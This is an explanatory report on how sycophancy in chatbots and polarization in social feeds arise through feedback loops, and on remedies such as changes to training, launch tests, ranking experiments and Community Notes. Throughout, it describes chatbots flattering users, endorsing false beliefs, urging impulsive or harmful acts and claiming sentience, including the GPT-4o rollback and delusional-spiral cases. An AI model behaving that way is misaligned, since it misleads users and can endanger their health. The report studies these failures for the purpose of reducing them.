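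Tips based on visual errors will also become outdated as image generators improve. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead taught people about persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. The lesson also reminded them that persuasive language does not prove a claim false. It did not significantly widen the average gap between belief in true and false claims in an experiment with 749 US adults. On topics people found unfamiliar, it widened the gap by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, though the true effect could be close to zero.

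Belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, at 5.08 to 5.09 points, so the evidence that this remedy is harmless is better than for most of the others. The reminder may matter when the tactics are taught to an AI model. When Guo and colleagues taught them to Gemini 2.5 Flash without the reminder, the model's belief score for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82. With the reminder, its score rose for true claims and fell for false ones.

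## Interrupting the loop in model training

A developer can let users' approval influence training by turning thumbs-up clicks into a reward signal, training a reward model on people's ratings, or releasing whichever version users prefer in a trial. It can also have an earlier chatbot write the example answers for the next one, which passes on whatever the earlier chatbot learned about pleasing people. The developer can change each of these practices separately, and the benefit of doing so depends on how much training amplifies a small reward for agreement.

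### How a small reward becomes a large bias

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. An idealised form of preference training multiplies these odds by exp(reward/β), where the reward is how much higher the answer scores than the alternative, and β sets how close the model must stay to its starting behaviour. A smaller β allows larger changes.

Suppose a model is equally likely to endorse a user's false belief or correct it, and endorsing it receives 0.5 more reward. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(1), or about 2.7, which raises its probability from 50% to 73%. The table shows what happens if the developer repeats the training.

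| Rounds of training | Each round starts from the latest model | Each round starts from the original model | Latest model, with a penalty of 0.5 for endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 50% |

When each training round starts from the latest model, endorsement keeps rising although the reward for it stays the same, because each round adds to the increase from earlier rounds. The loop's gain would exceed 1 only if the reward grew as the model became more flattering. A developer can avoid this build-up by starting each round from the original model, unless flattery returns through new ratings or example answers.

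Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result, in which every answer has its own reward. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by this ratio:

average of exp(reward/β) over endorsing answers ÷ average of exp(reward/β) over correcting answers

(Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) The exponential gives the highest-scoring answers most of the influence, so average rewards can be misleading. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten endorsements score 0.5 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 3. Endorsements score lower on average, at 0.75. Gentle training (β = 10) lowers the share of endorsements from 50% to 49%, but strong training (β = 0.5) raises it to 85%.

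The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is β times the logarithm of the ratio, or 0.5 in the first example. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the rest of the trained model's behaviour as little as possible.

They also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion, and generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy where the reward model scores corrections higher.

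A thumbs-up button collects people's ratings of answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger in such ratings, because a rater who holds the false belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI published a detailed account on 2 May.

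The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can do this even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose the primary signal scores endorsements of false beliefs 0.3 lower than corrections, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.7 higher. With β at 0.5, training on the primary signal alone lowers endorsement from 50% to 35%. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the total weight, the two cancel out and endorsement stays at 50%. If it gets half the weight, endorsement rises to 60%.

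OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

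User approval served both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked. If approval is a poor measure of good advice, a trial that measures approval will not reveal the problem.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

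OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", writing that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation. Its evidence on memory came from only some cases. The episode shows that a clearly sycophantic model can pass a large company's tests, but it is weaker evidence that thumbs-up clicks made the model sycophantic. It also does not show a loop growing, because OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could train another version on the reactions to it.

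OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against launching is testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

### Experiments that train on users' reactions

*PRISM-X* includes a controlled comparison, which the GPT-4o case lacks. Kirk and colleagues found that models trained on participants' ratings scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, on ten-point scales, than models without this training. Participants rated answers to their own messages, as in the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, but the study had no independent raters for comparison.

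The mix of users in training also matters. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small model in conversations with simulated users and used each user's emotional reaction as the reward. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole.

Before training, the model told 34% of the posters who were at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

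The model could still distinguish at-fault posters from innocent ones about as well as before, as measured by d′, but it sided more readily with everyone because it could not identify which users wanted validation. Asking for honesty did little to prevent this. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 when they made no request.

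A flattering chatbot could attract more people who want validation, and the next version would then learn from them. By a rough calculation from these figures, each extra point of endorsement would have to raise the share of validation-seekers by about 2.5 to 3.3 points for the gain of this loop to exceed 1. That seems a lot, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how endorsement affects that share. Their users were also simulated, and *PRISM-X* found that simulated users can respond to chatbots very differently from real ones.

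### Does sycophancy come from preference training?

Removing users' approval from training will do little to reduce flattery if the flattery comes from elsewhere. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After the supervised stage, in which a model learns from example answers, every sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed during preference training.

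| Behaviour | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Gives flattering or evasive personal advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

The nine changes average only +0.3 points. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for text that activated each model's internal representation of sycophancy. Supervised and preference data activated it to a broadly similar degree, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples.

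Percentage points can understate the effect of preference training when a model already agrees with users most of the time. Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, which doubles the odds of agreement. In the model of training above, the same doubling would raise a 50% rate to 67%.

Preference training may also have contributed indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading AI models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the supervised examples. A developer could therefore pass the influence of users' approval from one model to the next without using any ratings.

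Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, attribute more of the sycophancy to the preference stage. They studied OLMo 3, the one model in the table whose scores all rose at that stage. When they trained the model on the preferred answers without the rejected ones, sycophancy rose less than half as much. They conclude that the model learned a difference in behaviour between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers. Filtering out up to 60,000 training examples had only a weak effect on sycophancy, although the same filtering worked for other unwanted behaviours.

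Some of the dispute is about what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the question included a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B". Such suggestions already influenced every model that had only been pre-trained, and a professor's opinion influenced each of these models more than an unreliable stranger's did.

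In another test, the user objected to the model's correct answer without giving a reason. Models that had only been pre-trained mostly kept their answers, while all later versions gave them up more often. This tendency was already present after supervised training. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

Yao and colleagues also warn against treating a low rate of changed answers as resistance to flattery. A model changes its answer when the user's influence exceeds the model's preference for its original answer. Later training made models much more confident in their answers, so they changed them less often even when the user's words influenced them just as much.

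The two newest studies still conflict. Yang and colleagues found that models gave in to objections more often after pre-training than after supervised training. The results may differ because their simulated users escalated from a simple objection to arguments and citations, and because their models wrote full answers instead of choosing a letter. All three teams tested mainly small open models, none of which was trained on clicks from a large chatbot's users.

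Preference training may be the main route by which users' reactions reach the next version of a chatbot, even if it adds little to the total level of sycophancy. A developer who wants to interrupt the loop should therefore close this route, as well as the one through example answers written by earlier chatbots. Reducing the overall level of sycophancy also requires work on the earlier stages of training.

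### Changing what earns a reward

**Giving approval less weight** is the most direct change. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends it when pleasing users conflicts with giving them a correction they need. This loses information, since OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could keep some of it by sending thumbs-down reports to staff instead of using them as a reward. The developer could also reward other qualities that users like, such as specific detail.

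Leaving out ratings from people who want validation would be harder, because they rarely say so. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, it learned to side at least 96% of the time with users who wanted validation, whether or not those users were at fault.

**Delayed ratings** would let people judge advice after seeing how it turned out. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but neither of its two posts on the episode reports a test of the idea. Many people would not answer a question about last month's conversation. Those who did might still be grateful for advice that had wrongly convinced them they were right.

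**Agreement penalties** follow directly from the mathematics, but Shapira and colleagues did not test their formula in training. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system chose among several candidate answers. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, because a penalty on all agreement would also penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. Users often only imply what they believe, and a model under strong training pressure may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

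Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties, and the results varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. One penalty eliminated the unwanted endorsement in one run, reduced it in another and failed in a third.

**Feedback from rules or another model** removes the human rater. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for this approach, but a model can still pick up users' preferences indirectly. Zhang and colleagues replaced users' emotional reactions as the reward with scores from a separate model, which judged the whole conversation without being told what the user wanted. Under the original reward, raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% increased endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 17 points. With the new scores, the increase was 13 points. The judge model could read the users' pleased replies, which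 probably influenced its scores.

Models can become more likely to agree with users even when training rewards answers that pass automatic checks. In the study by Yang and colleagues, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final stage of training, which used such rewards, compared with 2.2 points in preference training.

### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the user states an opinion. The developer records the model's answer to a plain question, then adds a phrase such as "I like answer A", where A is wrong, and trains the model to repeat its original answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on Google's models.

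| Model | Resisted the wrong suggestion | Accuracy on plain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

The gain was smallest for the strongest model, which also lost about a point of accuracy. The training answers have to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it resisted wrong suggestions less often than before.

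*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) tests a newer variant in which the model learns from answers it produces during training. Across three models, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 10.9–18.1% to 6.7–8.6%, and accuracy on questions that didn't include a user's opinion hardly changed.

These are the best-measured results for any of the remedies, but they apply most clearly to questions of fact. The test by Irpan and colleagues put the user's suggestion in the first message, so it did not measure whether the model gives in to later objections. The method also needs a version of the question without the user's opinion. A user's account of a family quarrel has no such version because it mixes the facts with the user's opinion. If the model already gives a flattering answer to the plain question, consistency training will preserve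 that answer.

### Tests that can block a launch

A launch test doesn't change the training, but it can stop a flattering version from reaching users, whichever stage of training caused the flattery. It works only if it measures the right behaviour. Zhang and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and empathy tests on their trained models. On one widely used sycophancy test, the main models stayed within about 4 points of their original score, although their endorsement of at-fault posters had risen by 6 to 25 points. Another test counted warm replies as validating even when those replies explained what the poster had done wrong.

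Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a model separately with users who are at fault and users who are innocent, and including users who ask for honesty. A developer could add users who object to a correct answer, since Yao and colleagues found that this triggers a different behaviour. The developer should also set the pass mark before seeing the A/B test results, so that it cannot lower the standard because users are enthusiastic about a new version.

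Measured sycophancy in OpenAI's models fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Wizwand, a site that collects test results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model in *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, where lower is better. Its *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that, in early tests with live users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These comparisons don't show which remedy worked, because the two models differ in many ways.

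Developers now use system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, to describe changes made throughout training. In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data mix to how answers are graded in reinforcement learning. This matches Yang and colleagues' advice to work on every stage, although the improvements described in the card concern security boundaries and staying within a task more than flattery.

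According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise at the user too much, had become slightly more common. A developer that tests only for flattery could miss this increase, so a launch test should count unfair criticism as well as undeserved praise.

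## Interrupting the loop in feed ranking

Anyone who can change a feed can weaken the loop between readers' reactions and the ranking at several points.

| Change to the feed | Example | Link it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a signal | Give no extra credit for likes and shares | Reactions → rank |
| Lower hostile content | Move attacks on the other party far down | Rank → exposure to hostility |
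| Raise content approved across divides | Favour posts that both left and right value | One side's approval → rank |
| Add outside material | Insert news from outlets the user does not follow | Past behaviour → what the feed offers |
| Give users control | Offer a feed that ignores past behaviour | Past behaviour → rank, for those who choose it |

Removing a signal is the simplest change, but it may do little to reduce hostility. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*) found that political posts on X attract more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attract no more than moderate ones. Giving engagement less weight might therefore remove moderate political posts along with hostile ones. In the 2020 trials, removing reshares did not change opinions. In simulations by D'Ignazi and colleagues,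 personalization mattered more than the reward for likes and shares.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues compared several of the other options in one experiment. They invited researchers to submit ranking methods, chose three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the first posts, usually about 50, to the team's server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so everyone experienced the same delay.

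The study ran for six months from September 2024, through the US presidential election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the control group or to one of five rankers. In the table, polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks a result that would be unlikely (p < 0.05) if the ranker had no effect.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
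|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, outrage and fearmongering | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones an AI model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
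| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, on a 100-degree scale. The estimates suggest people felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

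General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but reported experience on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. The study found no clear effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, or support for political violence. It also found no clear effect on knowledge of the news, even from Add News.

Stray and colleagues report that active use rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. Participants spent about three minutes a day on X in the tracked browser, so the increase on X is roughly 11%. The paper presents these figures as averages for all five rankers, but they are almost identical to its results for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone. A simple average of all five gives an increase of only 0.13 minutes a day on X.

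The likely cause is the statistical model, which compares people who share a start date. The control group had the same assigned start date as those two rankers, while the other three started a month later. The time results therefore show that some rankers can reduce polarization without driving people off X, but they don't show this for prosocial ranking in general.

### How far to trust the 1.5 degrees

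Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the last one. People who left in the first two weeks cannot have been reacting to a ranker, because nobody's feed had changed yet. Later departures could bias the result if, for example, a ranker drove away the most partisan users. Survey completion was almost equal across the groups, which makes such bias less likely but does not rule it out.

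The team had planned in advance to pool the results from the five rankers, and all five estimates are in the same direction. But the pooled result cannot show which ranker works best. The most and least effective rankers differ by 0.033 standard deviations, which chance could explain, so the study does not show that adding news works better than cross-party approval.

The polarization result is also fairly fragile. After a strict correction for testing ten main outcomes, the worse user experience would still be statistically significant, but the fall in polarization would not. The 1.5-degree figure, taken alone, falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

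The polarization estimate combines surveys taken just before the November election and just before the January inauguration. More people answered the November survey, when the three rankers that replaced or added posts had been running on Facebook for only one or two weeks. The estimate is therefore partly a short-term effect, although Stray and colleagues suspect that it reflects people's long-run response.

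The extension could not change feeds on phones. Participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the tracked browser, but half of them reported using social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total. Changing the phone feeds as well might have had a larger effect.

### Ten days of less hostility on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostile content alone. They recruited 1,256 people whose X feeds contained some politics, and used a language model to flag posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, they altered the feeds for seven days. In one experiment, they moved the flagged posts far down, so participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a parallel experiment, they added about 11 such posts a day.

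Participants who saw less hostility felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The matching effects in opposite directions are good evidence that hostile posts affect feelings. Engagement did not change significantly, and most participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

The 2.1 degrees is not directly comparable with the 1.5 degrees in the longer study, because Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party and Stray and colleagues the gap between the two parties, which can also narrow because people like their own side less. The plausible range for the 2.1 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the studies do not show that the effect weakens over time.

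Both teams estimate that their results equal about two and a half to three years of the long-term rise in US polarization. But the short experiment measured feelings one day after it ended, and Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* notes that nobody knows whether the change lasts.

### Would the effects grow if everyone's feed changed?

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect for two main reasons. Less polarized users might share fewer hostile posts with their friends, and politicians and journalists might write more constructively if that gained them readers. They cite research in which people and publishers responded to such incentives, but their own experiment could not test either possibility.

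The earlier formula for a loop's total effect implies that the 1.5 degrees would double only if the loop through friends and writers had a gain of 0.5, meaning that each degree of improvement led to another half a degree. No study has measured that gain.

Writers could also adapt in unhelpful ways. The two Uprank Bridging rankers favour personal stories, so a politician might learn to put an attack inside a personal story.

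A test would have to change the feeds of whole communities. A platform could choose regions where people mostly follow local politicians and newspapers, then randomly give the new ranking to none, a tenth, half or all of the users in each region. If users who kept the old ranking also became less hostile where more of their neighbours had the new one, the effect must have reached them through friends or writers. Scoring the politicians' and newspapers' posts for hostility would help separate the two routes. The trial would need to last long enough for writers to notice what now succeeds, probably many months.

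### How bridging works

Bridging-based ranking rewards content that people approve of even though they usually disagree. Its largest use is Community Notes, in which X users write short corrections or added context for posts and others rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if it wins approval across viewpoints. The process has four steps:

1. A contributor writes a note on a post, usually with a source.
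2. Other contributors rate it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without asking about politics. In practice, the estimate closely follows the divide between left and right.
4. The algorithm estimates how much of the note's support comes from viewpoint and how much is left over. X shows the note if the remainder is high enough.

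The algorithm predicts each rating as follows:

rating = usual rating + rater's generosity + note's appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose eight left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and two right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) judge two notes. The usual rating is 0.30, no rater is unusually generous, and a note needs an appeal of 0.40.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average from the left | 1.00 | 0.75 |
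| Average from the right | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Average of all ten ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Slant | −0.50 | 0 |
| Appeal | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but its support comes entirely from the left, so X would show only note B.

The algorithm also pulls every note's appeal towards zero, which most affects notes with few ratings. If the pull counts as one extra rating showing no appeal, note B's score is 0.41 with ten ratings but 0.38 with five. Real notes on X generally need at least ten ratings before everyone can see them.

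Bridging therefore makes a note's visibility depend less on one side's enthusiasm. It can also hide a true correction that only one side accepts, and it doesn't prevent errors that both sides share. The weak result for Diverse Approval is little evidence about this kind of bridging, because that ranker used an AI model's guesses about what each party would value, which the team had not systematically checked against real people's ratings.

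### How fast and how far notes work

Studies of the Community Notes that X does show are fairly encouraging. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 97% of the examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and other research in which reposts dropped by 46% after a note appeared.

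Timing limits the benefit, because a note cannot undo earlier reposts. If a post would get 80% of its reposts before the note appears, reducing the rest by 46% prevents only about 9% of the total.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analysed 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Among notes that received a verdict, the median wait was about six hours, and a tenth waited nearly two days. More than 70% of all the notes had no verdict, either because too few people had rated them or because the algorithm had blocked them for one-sided support.

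### AI begins to write the notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only humans rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. In an early count, the Columbia Journalism Review found eight AI accounts writing 5–10% of visible notes each day. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of visible notes, according to the news site Indicator.

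The largest AI writer belongs to X's Community Notes team. Miller and colleagues, who built it, report that it wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026 but used only 22% of contributors' ratings. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than a year earlier.

Raters seem to prefer AI notes to human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

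X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13% compared with 18%). The AI could respond only after users had flagged a post, so its notes tended to arrive later and receive fewer ratings.

X now shows fewer human-written notes than it did before AI began writing them. Humans wrote every note before September 2025. If AI still wrote at least 52% of the notes shown a year later, X now shows at most 89 human notes for every 100 it showed before. This may be because AI reached posts before human writers could, but the number of human authors, as counted by Indicator, was also mostly declining in 2025, when AI wrote few notes.

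X's AI writer also creates a new feedback loop. Its developers trained it on notes people had found helpful, and it filters out drafts it expects raters to reject. Because the ratings have to come from both sides, the training does not reward flattering only one side. But the filters can create exposure bias, because a useful kind of note that they wrongly reject gets few ratings. Notes by humans and other AI writers can still reveal the mistake, so losing those writers would make the system harder to correct.

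### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options users have to change them. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Under Articles 34 and 35, these large platforms must assess and reduce serious risks from their design, including risks to public debate and elections. That duty could cover any link in a feed loop, but the Act does not specify which posts to rank first and leaves the choice of remedy largely to the platform. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

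A feed without profiling helps only people who choose it and can keep it. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make such a feed easier to select on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop switching users back to the profiled one. Long-time users might also keep following accounts that the old ranking introduced, as users did in the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. This was the Commission's first fine under the Act, and it did not concern ranking. In January 2026, the Commission widened its investigation of X to examine the risks of its recommender systems, including the move to ranking based on Grok. In February, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing personalized recommendations, infinite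 scrolling, autoplay and notifications. The TikTok case is about compulsive use rather than polarization, but in it the Commission treats the design of a feed as something a regulator can order a company to change.

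## Interrupting the loop in conversations and among users

Delusional spirals are conversations in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. In a mathematical model of these spirals, making the chatbot truthful and warning users that it flatters both help, but neither is enough. Results from experiments on people are less encouraging for warnings, and more encouraging for chatbots that give users evidence against a false belief.

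### A spiral in a perfectly logical user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a user who wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe, and the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
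2. The chatbot looks up two facts, such as two news headlines. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, true or not.
4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

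Suppose the first reply gives a fact that suggests vaccines are dangerous. Such a fact has a 3/5 chance of turning up if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. The user's confidence that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%, and a second such reply raises it to 69%. Once misleading replies outnumber accurate ones by twelve, the user is more than 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues treat 99% as the point at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

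The loop arises because a user who is more confident in the false belief voices it more often, and so gets more replies that support it. The table gives the chance that the next reply supports the false belief. These figures follow from the model's rules but are not in the paper.

| Chatbot | User 50% sure of the falsehood | 77% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Always sycophantic, but reports only true facts | 40% | 53% | 64% |
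| Always sycophantic, and free to invent facts | 50% | 77% | 99% |

Above 50%, the user tends to drift further from the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. Hardly any simulated users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly.

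They also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random. It misled some users, but always fewer than a sycophantic chatbot that departed from impartiality equally often. The difference comes from the feedback loop, because random errors do not depend on what the user said.

### Truthful answers and warned users

Making the sycophantic chatbot report only true facts reduced the spirals but did not end them. When the chatbot has two facts to choose from, at least one supports the falsehood 64% of the time. If a user hears three more facts supporting the falsehood than opposing it early on, the user is 77% sure of it, and the facts the chatbot selects after that tend to increase this confidence. The model's rules also imply that if the conversation never ended, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with fewer than 1% with an impartial chatbot.

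In the model, a warned user knows how a chatbot chooses sycophantic replies but not how often it gives them, and estimates that frequency along with the truth about vaccines. Spirals became much rarer with the warning, but they still occurred significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, spirals became less frequent because such constant agreement is easy to notice.

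Warned users reached false conclusions more often with a sycophantic chatbot that was truthful than with one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selected truths leave fewer statistical signs of sycophancy than invented facts do. Still, combining warnings with truthfulness was safer than truthfulness alone.

We can calculate an upper limit on the remaining risk, although the paper does not do so. Let *a* be the chance that a warned user becomes 99% sure of a claim when it is true, and *b* the chance when it is false. A user who starts at 50% and understands the chatbot correctly must be right at least 99% of the time when they reach 99% confidence. So *b* is at most *a*/99, and since *a* cannot exceed 1, *b* is at most 1/99, or about 1%. This limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible, so the risk may be higher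 with some chatbots.

The remaining risk to warned users is therefore small, and matters mainly because there are so many users. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. The model cannot predict how many real users would spiral, because its numbers are arbitrary and its simulated users learn about the world only from the chatbot.

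### Reported cases

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, but he survived. Chandra and colleagues, who recount the case, report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases, and that serious ones had been linked to at least 14 deaths.

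The press calls this "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that this is not a recognised diagnosis. Two members of Dohnány and colleagues' team, which ran the paranoia simulations, have seen similar dynamics in British patients with emerging psychosis and mania. Case reports cannot show how many of these people would have become ill without a chatbot.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which examined the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, by their own or their family's account. The study used an AI model to label all 391,562 messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot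 expressed romantic interest. This correlation may not be causal, since a user's growing attachment could explain both the romantic messages and the longer conversations.

The constant agreement fits the model, but the topics often do not. Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved AI sentience. The chatbot would have struggled to find headlines about a theory the user had just invented. The median conversation had only 14 messages, while some users exchanged tens of thousands over several months, so their beliefs probably grew across conversations. Because the study had no comparison group, it does not show that these users received more flattery than others.

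Warnings might not have helped everyone. Torres and another man, Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but both continued to spiral.

### Warning labels

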